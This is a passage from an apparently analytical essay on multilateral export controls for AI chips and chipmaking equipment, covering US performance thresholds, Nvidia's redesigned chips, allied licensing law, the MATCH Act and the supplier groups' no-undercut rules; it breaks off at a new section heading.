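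The controls covered only chips that met both conditions, so a designer could legally avoid them by changing one. Nvidia made the A800 and H800 with slower links for Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China*. The H800 kept the H100's full TPP of 15,832, more than three times the limit, but its link speed fell from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Intel did something similar with its Gaudi 2 chip. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the US government's view that such chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

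In October 2023 the government removed the link-speed condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to put a chip on the list. The list now covered the A800, the H800 and the RTX 4090, a gaming card that DIGITIMES included among the affected products.

The 2023 rule also introduced performance density. Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* says this measure was added to stop buyers from replacing each restricted chip with several small ones. If Nvidia had divided the H100's design into four equal chips, each would have had a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 limit, but its density would still have been 19.4 because its area would also have been a quarter of the original.

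Nvidia responded with the H20. It performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under a limit of 2,400 in the new rule. Its density, which is TPP divided by chip area, is about 2.9, below another limit of 3.2. The H20 uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100 with much of its capacity switched off, and the idle silicon lowers the density because it still counts towards the area.

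| Chip | Speed at 16 bits (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB per second) | Listed under the 2022 rule | Listed under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

The H20 is much weaker than the H800 for training, so the 2023 rule had some effect. But Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the original H100. This made it a good chip for running finished models, because a chip answering users often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating. Neither TPP nor density measures memory speed. In April 2025 the US government began to require licences for the H20 by writing to Nvidia, without changing the thresholds.

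### The thresholds in force

The US entry for processors now has two tiers. For data-centre chips they are as follows.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Chips for other markets, such as gaming cards, are exempt below a TPP of 4,800. The lower tier works somewhat like the MTCR's Category II. When the government created it in 2023, it let exporters ship some of these chips after notifying officials. High-bandwidth memory has a separate limit of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the memory package. That limit doesn't apply to memory already joined to a processor if the device's main function is processing.

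These figures date from 2023 and 2024. A large US rule took effect on 19 November 2026, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists no changes to the processor thresholds.

Since January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security has used two newer limits, a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 and a memory speed of 6,500 gigabytes per second, to decide which export license applications for China get case-by-case review. These limits affect how officials treat an application, but the chips stay on the control list. Unlike the main thresholds, they take memory speed into account.

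The November 2026 rule adds a limit on whole data centres. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 758 H100s) to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one. Limiting the total prevents customers from getting around a limit on single chips by spreading the work over more of them.

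### Chip generations and annual meetings

Nvidia announced the A100 in May 2020, the H100 in March 2022 and the B200 in March 2024, and has since promised a new generation every year. The B200's TPP is about 36,000, which is 7.2 times that of the A100 a little under four years earlier. TPP therefore grew by roughly two-thirds a year. At that pace, by the end of a review as long as the NSG's, new chips would be more than four times as powerful as those on sale when it began.

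As chips get faster, a control list with a fixed performance minimum becomes too broad, because ordinary products improve until they cross it. The RTX 4090 was an early case. New chips stay on the list, since greater speed alone only raises their scores. An overly broad list costs exporters money and takes up officials' time, but members can correct it at the next annual meeting without much harm.

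Redesigned chips are more urgent. The A800 became public about a month after the October 2022 rule, and the US government, acting alone, took a year to respond. A club would almost certainly have been slower, because it would have had to persuade five or six governments at an annual plenary and then wait for each to change its own regulations. In the meantime, customers could have bought as many chips as the factories would make. The Bureau of Industry and Security has defended quick action by arguing that a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts.

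A list of chipmaking equipment would go out of date more slowly. ASML has sold only two main families of EUV machine, and a customer needs years to bring one into full production. Members could probably keep the list current by meeting once a year.

### Thresholds that move by themselves

One remedy is to index the thresholds, so that they change automatically, by a formula or timetable that members agree on once. The US list had a small example in early 2025. Foundries and packaging companies had to presume that an advanced chip was a controlled AI chip, but they could overcome the presumption by showing that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, this limit was to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

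Choosing what to tie the index to is harder. If the United States had raised its October 2022 performance limit of 4,800 as fast as Nvidia's best chips improved, the limit would have passed the H100's score of 15,832 by early 2025. The H100 would then have dropped off the list while Chinese companies still badly wanted it. Tying the index to the best chip keeps the list short but gives up the aim of denying useful chips to a named country.

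John Moolenaar (2025), chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, proposed a different index in a letter to the US commerce secretary. Under this "rolling technical threshold", the United States would sell China only chips at most marginally better than the best one China could make in commercial quantities. An annual intelligence assessment would set the level, using TPP, density, link speed and memory speed. Moolenaar also wanted to cap China's total computing power at 10% of America's, to prevent "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips".

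The reasoning is sound for a club focused on denial, because withholding a chip that the buyer can already make achieves little. But members would have to agree every year on how good Huawei's chips were and how many SMIC could produce, which would be difficult. A government whose companies wanted to sell would have a reason to prefer a high estimate. Members could judge the quality of the chips fairly well from Huawei's published specifications, but not the number SMIC could produce.

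A club focused on safeguards would have no target country to measure against. It could tie its threshold to the computing power needed to train a leading model, but that figure also changes. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the training compute of frontier models has doubled about every six months, while the European Union's AI Act has a fixed threshold and no formula for adjusting it. Ansari also lists more efficient algorithms as a threat to controls based on computing power. If a given ability needs less computation each year, a club worried about that ability should lower its threshold, while a club worried about who is ahead should raise it. Members would need to agree on which concern mattered to them before writing a formula.

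An index cannot fix a measure that no longer describes the technology. A 2004 review found that an older US measure of computer speed did not properly distinguish specialised high-performance computers from ordinary machines built with cheap microprocessors. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) announced a replacement. TPP has a similar defect because it does not account for memory speed, and it took people to notice the omission.

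### Standing experts and approval by silence

A permanent technical panel could look for such defects between meetings. The Australia Group's expert body is a better model than the NSG's, which acts only on request. A chip panel would need engineers who could examine a new product's specifications within days and tell members whether it could substitute for a listed chip. Many people with this knowledge work for the companies that design, make or buy the chips. The US government consulted its industry advisory committees extensively when it revised the thresholds in 2023, which gave it expertise but also gave interested companies a voice. A club could ask companies for data and leave the recommendation to government scientists.

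The panel's advice would still need approval. The Australia Group has sometimes changed its lists between plenaries by a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes if no member objects within a set period. A chip club could do the same with a period of, say, 30 days. This procedure would have suited the case of the A800, since the necessary change was simple and the evidence was in the chip's specifications.

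A silence procedure lets members adopt a change without waiting for a meeting, but any member can still object, so it would not have overcome Russia's opposition at Wassenaar. In a chip club, the objection is more likely to come from a friendly government whose own company has just designed a product that falls outside the existing controls. The United States would have been in that position with the H800, and South Korea might be with a new type of memory.

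The club could reduce the damage by letting controls take effect before members agree on them. If the panel found that a new chip was equivalent to a listed one, members would require licences for it at once, and the requirement would lapse after six months unless they confirmed it. A government that wanted to protect a sale would then have to argue its case while exports were on hold. None of the three groups has such a rule, and governments might refuse to let a panel's finding bind them even for six months. A weaker version, modelled on the American letter about the H20, would leave the decision to each government but have it promise in advance to send its exporters a similar letter within days.

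## National implementation: each member licenses under its own law

A change to a supplier group's list applies to exporters only once governments write it into their own law. In early 2020, the Australia Group's members agreed to add 24 chemicals that can be used to make Novichoks, the family of nerve agents used in the 2018 attack in Salisbury, England. The next day, companies could still export these chemicals under the same rules as before.

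### From an agreed list to a licence

The US Bureau of Industry and Security added 24 chemicals to the US export control list on 17 June 2020, about four months after the Australia Group had agreed on the change. From then on, American exporters needed a licence to ship them to most countries outside the group. In the European Union, the European Commission copies the supplier groups' changes into a common control list, usually once a year, and the European Parliament and the member governments then have two months to object, but national authorities issue the licences.

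Suppose a distributor in Ohio wants to send 200 kg of a listed chemical to a pesticide maker in Brazil, which isn't a member of the Australia Group. A licensing officer at the Bureau checks the chemical against the list entry and sends the case to the State, Defense and Energy departments, which have 30 days to give their views. The officials consider much the same factors as the group does, including whether a pesticide maker of this size needs 200 kg and whether it has diverted an earlier delivery. If the departments disagree, the case goes to a committee and then to more senior officials. The whole process is limited to 90 days.

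If the pesticide maker ordered from a German distributor instead, a different office would decide whether to license the export, using different intelligence and with no duty to reach the same decision.

### Why governments keep the decision

When a government refuses an export licence, a company in its own country loses money, and the company's workers sometimes lose their jobs. Governments are reluctant to let foreign officials impose that loss, and just as reluctant to let them approve a sale that the home government considers dangerous. National licensing prevents both. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* points out that the Wassenaar lists set a minimum, so any member can control more than the group has agreed.

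Commercial secrecy is another reason for members to license nationally. A licence application can contain the customer's name, the size of the order and the product's specifications. Under national licensing, a company has to trust only its own government with these details. If a chip club licensed jointly, details of ASML's orders could reach officials in Japan, where its lithography rivals Nikon and Canon are based.

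US law normally keeps licence applications confidential, but it lets Congress release them in some circumstances. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used this power to publish information about Nvidia's and AMD's applications to sell AI chips to China (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority*, 2026). This disclosure would probably make other members of a club more hesitant to share their companies' data with Washington.

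### What allied governments can control

A government can carry out a club's decision only if its own law allows it. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* surveys export control powers in the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It finds that all the allies can require licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that no existing supplier group has listed. The EU itself can't impose such controls, but Article 9 of its dual-use regulation lets member states do so for reasons of public security or human rights. Japan can do so under a foreign trade law from 1949.

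The allies lack most of the other tools that the United States uses.

| Power | United States | Netherlands and Germany | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing of items outside the groups' lists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chip controls that apply to all of China | Yes | No | No | No | In part |
| List of restricted buyers | Broad | None, only sanctions | Limited | Limited | Limited |
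| Catch-all control for advanced chip production | Yes | Possibly | No | No | No |
| Control over goods made abroad with its technology | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Japan's list of restricted buyers, for instance, covers only those involved with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. At the time of the survey, no ally had publicly put Chinese AI or chip companies on such a list. Taiwan then added Huawei and SMIC to its list in June 2025.

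The allies' laws look like this because most of them grew out of the supplier groups, which deal with weapons. The groups' rules also leave room for interpretation. The United States and its allies all restrict services that support weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security told Americans that helping a Chinese factory make advanced chips could amount to such support, and so needed a licence. Allied governments don't interpret their own rules that way. An American engineer therefore needed a licence to service a machine in an advanced Chinese factory, while a Dutch colleague doing the same job did not.

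National law also tends to apply only within a country's borders. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export hydrogen fluoride and other chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. CSIS cites a World Bank analysis which found that Japanese companies responded by moving production to their subsidiaries in South Korea. This was legal because Japan's controls did not cover goods made abroad with Japanese technology.

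A chip club's members could adopt a common list fairly quickly under existing laws. Common rules on buyers, services or foreign subsidiaries would often need new legislation from several parliaments. However, CSIS doesn't think legal powers fully explain when countries impose controls. The Netherlands and Japan had the power to control chipmaking equipment well before they used it.

### The 2023 arrangement

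The closest thing yet to a chip suppliers club is an arrangement between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. On 7 October 2022 the United States acted alone in imposing broad controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. US officials admitted that the controls would lose their effect if other suppliers didn't follow. In January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding that they have never published.

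The deal mainly concerned lithography. ASML has never shipped its EUV machines to China, but it was selling the previous generation there, which uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, project the image through a film of water to sharpen it. Just Security describes the deal as a countrywide ban on the most advanced immersion machines, with a licence requirement for older models.

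The two allies then wrote milder rules than this description suggests. The Netherlands announced its plans on 8 March 2023, and its controls took effect on 1 September. Japan announced its plans on 31 March, and its controls on 23 types of equipment took effect on 23 July. Both sets of controls required licences, and neither named China. CSIS cites a Reuters report that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial, whereas American officials generally do for controlled chips bound for China. Two governments could therefore list the same machine but treat licence applications for it differently.

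Kevin Wolf, a former US assistant secretary of commerce, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that the deal had three gaps. It put no limits on Dutch or Japanese citizens who helped Chinese factories make advanced chips, it didn't restrict sales to named buyers, and it had no specific controls on helping China build its own chipmaking equipment. Wolf concluded that Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell things to China that their American competitors couldn't.

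Chinese companies used the months between announcement and enforcement to buy chipmaking equipment. According to a Financial Times analysis that CSIS cites, China imported $5 billion of it in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. Some of that 72% increase may have come from ordinary expansion, since Chinese companies were also building factories for simpler chips, but the timing suggests many buyers were trying to beat the deadline.

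The Netherlands took even longer to control the older immersion machines, which its first rule didn't cover. It extended its controls to them only in September 2024, and Just Security reports that Chinese companies rushed to stockpile them in the meantime. The United States had used its own law in October 2023 to cover sales of some of these machines to advanced Chinese factories, so Just Security slightly overstates the gap when it considers the machines effectively unlicensed until September 2024. When the Dutch extension came in, ASML began applying to The Hague instead of Washington for the licences for those sales.

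The stockpile mattered because Chinese companies can use older machines to make more advanced processors through multi-patterning. In this technique, a factory prints a single layer of a chip in several passes and shifts the pattern slightly each time, so the lines lie closer together than the machine could print them in one pass. The process is slow and wastes more chips, but it works on older machines. Lithography machines also last for many years, so a late control can't undo the effect of earlier sales. A delay of this length would do less lasting damage with chips, which customers replace every few years.

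The arrangement did let two allies introduce controls outside any existing group, under laws they already had, within about six months of announcing them. A club could avoid much of the stockpiling if members agreed on a common starting date and required licences from the day of the announcement.

### How the foreign direct product rule works

Besides persuasion, the United States uses its foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology or software, or in plants whose main equipment comes from such technology. A non-American company can therefore need a US licence to sell a product that has never been in the United States.

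The United States restricted American sales to Huawei in 2019, but TSMC could still make the company's processors in Taiwan. In 2020 Washington extended the rule to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools. Like every advanced foundry, TSMC used such tools, so it stopped taking Huawei's orders. Taiwan's government did not have to pass a law or refuse a licence.

In December 2024 the United States widened the rule to cover foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any American chip. Under this rule, a chip counts as American if its manufacturer used American machines to make it, which according to CSIS includes effectively every chip. If a South Korean company builds an etching tool with a small controller chip from TSMC, the whole tool falls under US rules because TSMC made the chip with American machines. The company then needs a US licence to ship the tool to a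 restricted Chinese factory, even if the South Korean government allows the sale.

This solves several problems of national implementation, because a single government writes and interprets the rule, and it takes effect everywhere on the same day. But it works only while foreign manufacturers depend on American technology, and it gives them a reason to reduce that dependence. It also has to be enforced in other countries. The US government can fine a foreign company or cut it off from American parts, but it can't send its own inspectors into a warehouse in South Korea without that country's consent.

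### Exemptions for countries with equivalent controls

The United States exempts exports to some partners from these rules. In September 2024 the Commerce Department created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. It lets exporters send certain advanced items, including some chipmaking equipment and quantum computers, without a licence to countries that have adopted equivalent controls. Countries qualify item by item, according to a table the department keeps.

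The December 2024 rule on chipmaking equipment works similarly. It exempts exports from more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan and Germany, but not South Korea or Taiwan. CSIS expects that South Korea could gain an exemption by introducing controls equivalent to the American ones.

Such an exemption suits a club fairly well. Each country keeps its own law and licensing office, and its companies save time and paperwork if the law is strict enough. However, the US government alone decides whose controls are equivalent, a power that no member of the three supplier groups has over the others.

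Taiwan has gone further in a trade agreement with the United States. According to Just Security, Article 5.2 obliges Taiwan to amend its export regulations to incorporate the foreign direct product rule, and in return Taiwan gets better trading terms and access to the American market. Taiwanese officials would then enforce the rule under Taiwanese law, using powers in Taiwan that American officials don't have. The agreement also brings Taiwan's controls closer to its partners' without Taiwan having to be admitted to any group.

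The United States changes its chip controls often and sometimes loosens them, as it did for the H200 in January 2026. A country that copies these controls has to decide after each change whether to follow, and its parliament may object to a later version even if it approved the first.

### What the MATCH Act would do

The MATCH Act would add a deadline to the threat of extraterritorial control. It would require US officials to seek matching controls from every ally that makes important chipmaking equipment, and to apply American controls to the exports of any ally that didn't comply in time. News reports and commentaries give the deadline as either 150 or 240 days, because the bill has had more than one version.

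Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the first, the U.S. House's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), on 2 April. A Senate companion with sponsors from both parties, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), followed on 13 April. Baumgartner then offered a rewritten text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026).

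| | House bill as introduced | Rewritten House text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for US officials to list equipment and factories | 60 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension, once only | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Longest possible wait | 240 days | 300 days |
| Licensing policy that allies must match | Denial | Presumption of denial |

In one version 240 days is the longest possible wait, and in the other it is the ordinary deadline. In both, the countdown would start when the bill became law, before officials had finished listing the equipment. In 2023 Japan took 114 days to get from announcing its controls to enforcing them, and the Netherlands took 177, after months of talks. At that pace the Dutch would have missed a 150-day deadline.

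Under the rewritten text, US officials would either certify to Congress at the deadline that all the allies had matching controls or list those that did not. For the listed countries, the Commerce Department would have to control exports of the equipment to China and other countries of concern. It could claim jurisdiction over the machines directly, restrict the use of American components in them, or remove the exemptions that allies now have. It would also have to require licences for servicing machines in key Chinese factories and block exports from the listed countries to those factories. Officials would write to the chief executives of the affected foreign companies to explain the new obligations and penalties.

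An ally could satisfy the bill with its own legislation if that legislation had "the same practical effect" as the American controls. US officials could then lift the extra controls on that country, but they would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its policy. The bill's rewritten text counts weakening through "licensing administration policies or practices". A Dutch licensing officer who approved too many sales could therefore bring American controls back even if Dutch law hadn't changed, which is a sharp break with the supplier groups.

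### The Dutch objection

The Dutch government rejects the bill mainly because it would apply outside the United States. A foreign ministry spokesperson said that each country should set its own export rules and that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The government also sees economic risks for ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). On 27 November, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate" and promised to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in December (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*).

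China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expects about 20% in 2026. Part of this comes from repairs, software updates and training for machines that Chinese factories already own. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales would only push Chinese companies to build their own tools sooner. He may be right over a long enough period, though his company has an interest in the matter. China is already funding the development of such tools, so the question is how much the limits would speed it up.

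In April 2026 China adopted regulations that let it forbid foreign companies operating in China from complying with foreign laws that it considers improperly extraterritorial. Just Security warns that American law could forbid ASML to service a machine while Chinese law forbids it to obey the American rule. It proposes that the Netherlands adopt the controls as Dutch law, which it calls an assertion of Dutch sovereignty. The American rule would then be unnecessary, and China would lose its legal pretext.

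The Dutch are unlikely to see it that way while they face a foreign deadline for the decision. China could also retaliate against a Dutch law by other means. Still, the American complaint has some merit, because Chinese factories acquired many immersion machines while the Netherlands exercised its sovereignty in 2023 and 2024. The disagreement is partly about trust in Dutch licensing, which better procedures might resolve, and partly about whether China should have the machines at all, which no procedure would settle.

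### The defence bill of December 2026

Supporters of the MATCH Act have tried to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual US defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, a package of changes to the Senate's version was set to include the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips. By late August, all three bills were in the Senate's version. *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that three right-leaning groups then wrote to House leaders asking them to pass the measures.

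House and Senate leaders later agreed to include all three bills, and on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports his public support. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text or voted on it, so the bills were not yet law.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main terms of the compromise. Allies would have 150 days, as in the original bill. The negotiators softened their position on servicing, so companies such as ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban.

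The AI Overwatch Act would limit the American administration's discretion over chip exports. It would ban sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Partners in a club would then have to consider American legislators as well as licensing officials, since Congress could stop a sale that the administration had already approved.

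The STRIDE Act, which is meant to encourage cooperation, is not among the three. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in the same month as the MATCH Act. It would direct the State Department to work out shared objectives with allies and align controls across the chip supply chain. Just Security had described STRIDE as the carrot and MATCH as the stick. If the president signs the defence bill before the end of December with the 150-day deadline intact, the Netherlands and Japan will have until the end of May 2027 at the latest, unless Washington grants an extension.

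## The no-undercut rule

When each government issues its own licences, a buyer that one government turns away can place the same order in another country. Officials there may not know about the refusal, or they may approve the sale anyway so that their own company gets the business. Commercial interest was the main reason the Nuclear Suppliers Group made no progress in the 1980s, according to Tadeusz Strulak, the Polish ambassador who chaired it in 1992. When the members adopted their dual-use controls that year, they acknowledged in their *1992 Public statement Warsaw* (1992) that they had to keep commercial competition from compromising their shared aims.

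When a member of a supplier group refuses an export, it sends the other members a denial notification. Under the no-undercut rule, any member that then receives an application for an essentially identical export must consult the refusing member before approving it.

### The rule in each group

The Australia Group has published its version of the no-undercut rule. For equipment, two exports are essentially identical if the machines have the same or similar specifications and performance and go to the same consignee, the party that takes delivery. For chemicals and biological agents, the substance must be the same. The text is not quite clear on whether chemicals must also go to the same consignee. Presumably they must, because otherwise one refusal to sell a chemical to a suspicious trader would oblige every member to consult before selling it to anyone.

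The duty ends when the original refusal expires or the refusing government rescinds it. It also doesn't apply to refusals under a catch-all control, which covers unlisted goods. The group only encourages members to share information about those refusals. A buyer who can't get an unlisted pump in one country can therefore try another, where officials have no duty to ask anyone about the earlier refusal.

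The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) adopted its no-undercut procedure in 1992 along with its dual-use list. Members notify one another when they refuse to authorise a transfer of dual-use equipment or technology, and they don't approve such a transfer without first consulting the government that sent the notification. The group still describes the procedure this way in the account of its work that the IAEA reissued in May 2026. The NSG's dual-use guidelines are vaguer. Under them, members should consult "as necessary and appropriate", and an earlier refusal to the same end user is one factor to weigh.

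Some of the detail is in a separate memorandum of understanding between the governments. According to a summary of a British government file, *Pages 43-44 from FCO 177-695* (2023), the memorandum let its signatories exclude governments they considered undesirable. Without that power, they probably would not have shared their refusals, because a denial notification can reveal what a government knows about a buyer.

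The MTCR also has a formal no-undercut policy, according to *Nonproliferation* (2002), a study by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Before approving an export similar to one that another member has refused, a member must consult the country that refused it. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says MTCR members share their refusals to ensure that nobody gains a commercial advantage. The rule thus protects the refusing country's exporters as well as its security, which makes it easier for a government to refuse.

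The Wassenaar Arrangement has a much weaker rule. Its *Basic Documents* (2015) do not oblige members to refuse a transaction because another member has refused it. A member that approves an essentially identical transaction within three years of a refusal must notify all the others, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60, by which time the goods may already have arrived. This requirement applies only to goods on the two more sensitive parts of the dual-use list.

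### Consultation without a veto

Suppose the United States refuses to let Lam Research sell an etching machine to a factory in Malaysia, and the factory asks Tokyo Electron for a similar one. If a chip club had the Australia Group's rule, Japanese officials would find the American notice of refusal and ask Washington for its reasons. The Americans might have evidence that the factory passes machines on to a Chinese company, and Japan would probably refuse too after seeing it. But if the evidence didn't persuade the Japanese officials, they could approve the sale the same afternoon. Under Wassenaar's rule, they could approve it without asking and tell the other members up to two months later.

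A duty to consult is therefore mainly a way to exchange information. It also forces a government to explain itself to a partner before taking the partner's business, and the awkwardness may be enough to stop a marginal sale. It will not stop a government that has made up its mind. In December 2000, 32 of 34 NSG members declared at a special meeting that a planned Russian shipment of nuclear fuel to India would be inconsistent with Russia's commitments. Russia cited a safety exemption and shipped the fuel the next month. This wasn't undercutting, because no other member had refused the same order, but it shows that consultation can fail even when nearly every member objects.

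A veto would be stronger, but governments would have good reason to reject it. Washington could block a Japanese company's sale by refusing an American one that was unlikely to happen anyway. European Union law goes about halfway to a veto. Under the EU's dual-use regulation, member states must consult each other about refusals, and a government that approves the export regardless must explain its decision to the others. A chip club could ask the same of all its members and still let each government make its own decision.

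### What American auditors found in 2002

Members can consult about a refusal only if they know about it. GAO examined the groups' records in 2002 and found that the United States had refused 27 exports of items on the Australia Group's lists since 1996 and had reported none of these refusals to the group. The buyers were in countries such as China, India and Syria. Fifteen of the refusals were for chemicals that could be used to make toxic agents, and the rest were for equipment and technology.

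The State Department replied that it didn't have to report these refusals, because officials had made them for reasons unrelated to chemical or biological weapons. But the group's secretariat said that members should report every refusal of a listed item. In 13 of the 27 cases, the department's own paperwork showed that officials had reviewed the application for chemical and biological weapons concerns, and the department could not explain why it had not reported those refusals.

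GAO could not check other countries' licensing files in the same way, but it found that between 45% and 65% of the members of each group, including Wassenaar, had never reported a refusal. Three countries had sent about two-thirds of the 951 notifications on record. Some of the members that reported none may have had few applications to refuse. But officials also told GAO that several governments, including Australia, France and Japan, informally discouraged companies from applying for licences they were unlikely to get. If a company doesn't apply, there is no refusal to report, so the other members don't learn about the buyer.

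This would be a bigger problem in a chip club. A chemical distributor may deal with its licensing office a few times a year, whereas Nvidia and ASML talk to their governments constantly and usually know the answer before they file anything. A club that counted only formal refusals would miss many of the most important ones, so members would also have to report sales they had discouraged.

Notifications were also slow. The NSG had an electronic system that distributed them in two days on average. The Australia Group and the MTCR sent them on paper, weekly and monthly respectively. The chair of one group said that even a month's delay gave a country more than enough time to find another supplier. The United States added to the delay by waiting until the exporter had finished or given up its appeal. When GAO asked the State Department for past notifications, officials found the electronic ones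 within minutes but took six months to produce those from the two paper systems.

A more basic weakness was that the three groups with a no-undercut rule didn't share which exports they had approved. If a member ignored a notification and sold the goods, the others would learn of it only by accident or through intelligence. One State Department official told GAO that this was acceptable because the members were "self-policing" and the policy rested on trust. The United States nevertheless proposed in May 2002 that NSG members report their approvals, but others worried about giving away commercial secrets.

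Wassenaar members did report some approvals, but only in summary form every six months. Earlier that year, GAO had found that the entries for certain chipmaking equipment didn't show what the equipment could do or what the buyer meant to use it for, which made them of little use for judging what a country's factories could make.

The State Department maintained that GAO had found no shortcomings significant for non-proliferation. In its view, members gained more from sharing information about front companies and purchasing trends than from exchanging licence data. GAO's findings mean that nobody could tell how often buyers obtained refused goods from a second member, though they don't establish that any buyer did.

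These figures are 24 years old, and reporting may have improved. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *How do NSG participants exchange information?* states that exchanging notifications ensures that members consult first, but gives no numbers. Brockmann found in 2025 that the Australia Group had gone ten years without a major reform. The NSG has gone further with India. Since 2008, when it opened civilian nuclear trade with the country, its members have reported their approved transfers of specifically nuclear goods there. Governments will evidently share approvals when they care enough about one destination, as members of a club that wanted to deny chips to China would.

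### Two sellers of the same machine

Even perfect reporting would not remove the temptation to sell. Suppose two states, A and B, can each supply the same machine to a buyer who wants one. The sale earns the seller 5. If the buyer gets the machine, each state loses 3 in security, whoever sold it. If both states offer the machine, each has an even chance of making the sale, so it expects to earn 2.5 and lose 3.

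| | B refuses | B offers the machine |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −3, B: 2 |
| A offers the machine | A: 2, B: −3 | A: −0.5, B: −0.5 |

If B refuses, A gets 2 by selling and 0 by refusing. If B offers the machine, A expects −0.5 by offering it too and −3 by refusing, since the buyer gets the machine either way. Whatever B does, A does better by offering the machine, and the same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both offer the machine and expect −0.5 each, although each would have got 0 if both had refused.

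A denial notification doesn't help here and might make things worse, because B learns from it that A has dropped out and that B can have the whole sale to itself.

A penalty for offering the machine, such as losing easy access to a partner's technology, could hold the two states to a refusal. If A expects B to refuse, the penalty has to be more than 2, the net gain from selling alone. If A expects B to offer the machine, the penalty has to be more than 2.5, the amount A gains by offering it too. With a penalty between 2 and 2.5, each state refuses only as long as it trusts the other to do so.

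These figures assume that a state bears the cost as soon as it offers the machine. If only the state that completes the sale bears it, a cost above 2 still deters a state that trusts its partner not to sell. Deterring a state that expects its partner to sell would take a cost above 5, because its security will be damaged either way and any profit is better than none.

The penalty also has to be likely. If partners discover only half of all breaches, a penalty has to be 4 to have the same effect as a certain penalty of 2. GAO's finding about approvals matters so much because a member that can sell in secret has little to fear from the rule, however strict its wording.

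The prospect of losing future business can take the place of a formal penalty. Suppose a similar order comes up every year and a single breach ends the cooperation for good. A state that undercuts the others gains 2 at once and then loses 0.5 in every later year, so after four more orders it has lost everything it gained. A patient government would refuse to undercut, but a minister facing an election in 18 months might do it anyway.

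If the security loss is larger than the income, A no longer wants to take a sale that B has turned down. With a loss of 6, A gets −1 by selling alone and 0 if both refuse. But A may still sell if it doesn't know that B has refused. If A expects B to sell, competing for the order gives it 2.5 − 6 = −3.5, which is better than the −6 it expects from refusing. In this situation, a notification and a phone call are enough to prevent the sale.

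Much of the trade that the existing groups control is probably of this kind. A drum of chemicals earns a company very little, and no member wants to have supplied a nerve gas factory. An order for AI chips can be worth billions of dollars, and governments disagree about how much harm such a sale does. The no-undercut rule would therefore be harder to make work in a chip club than in the kind of trade where it works best.

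### When the buyer needs both states

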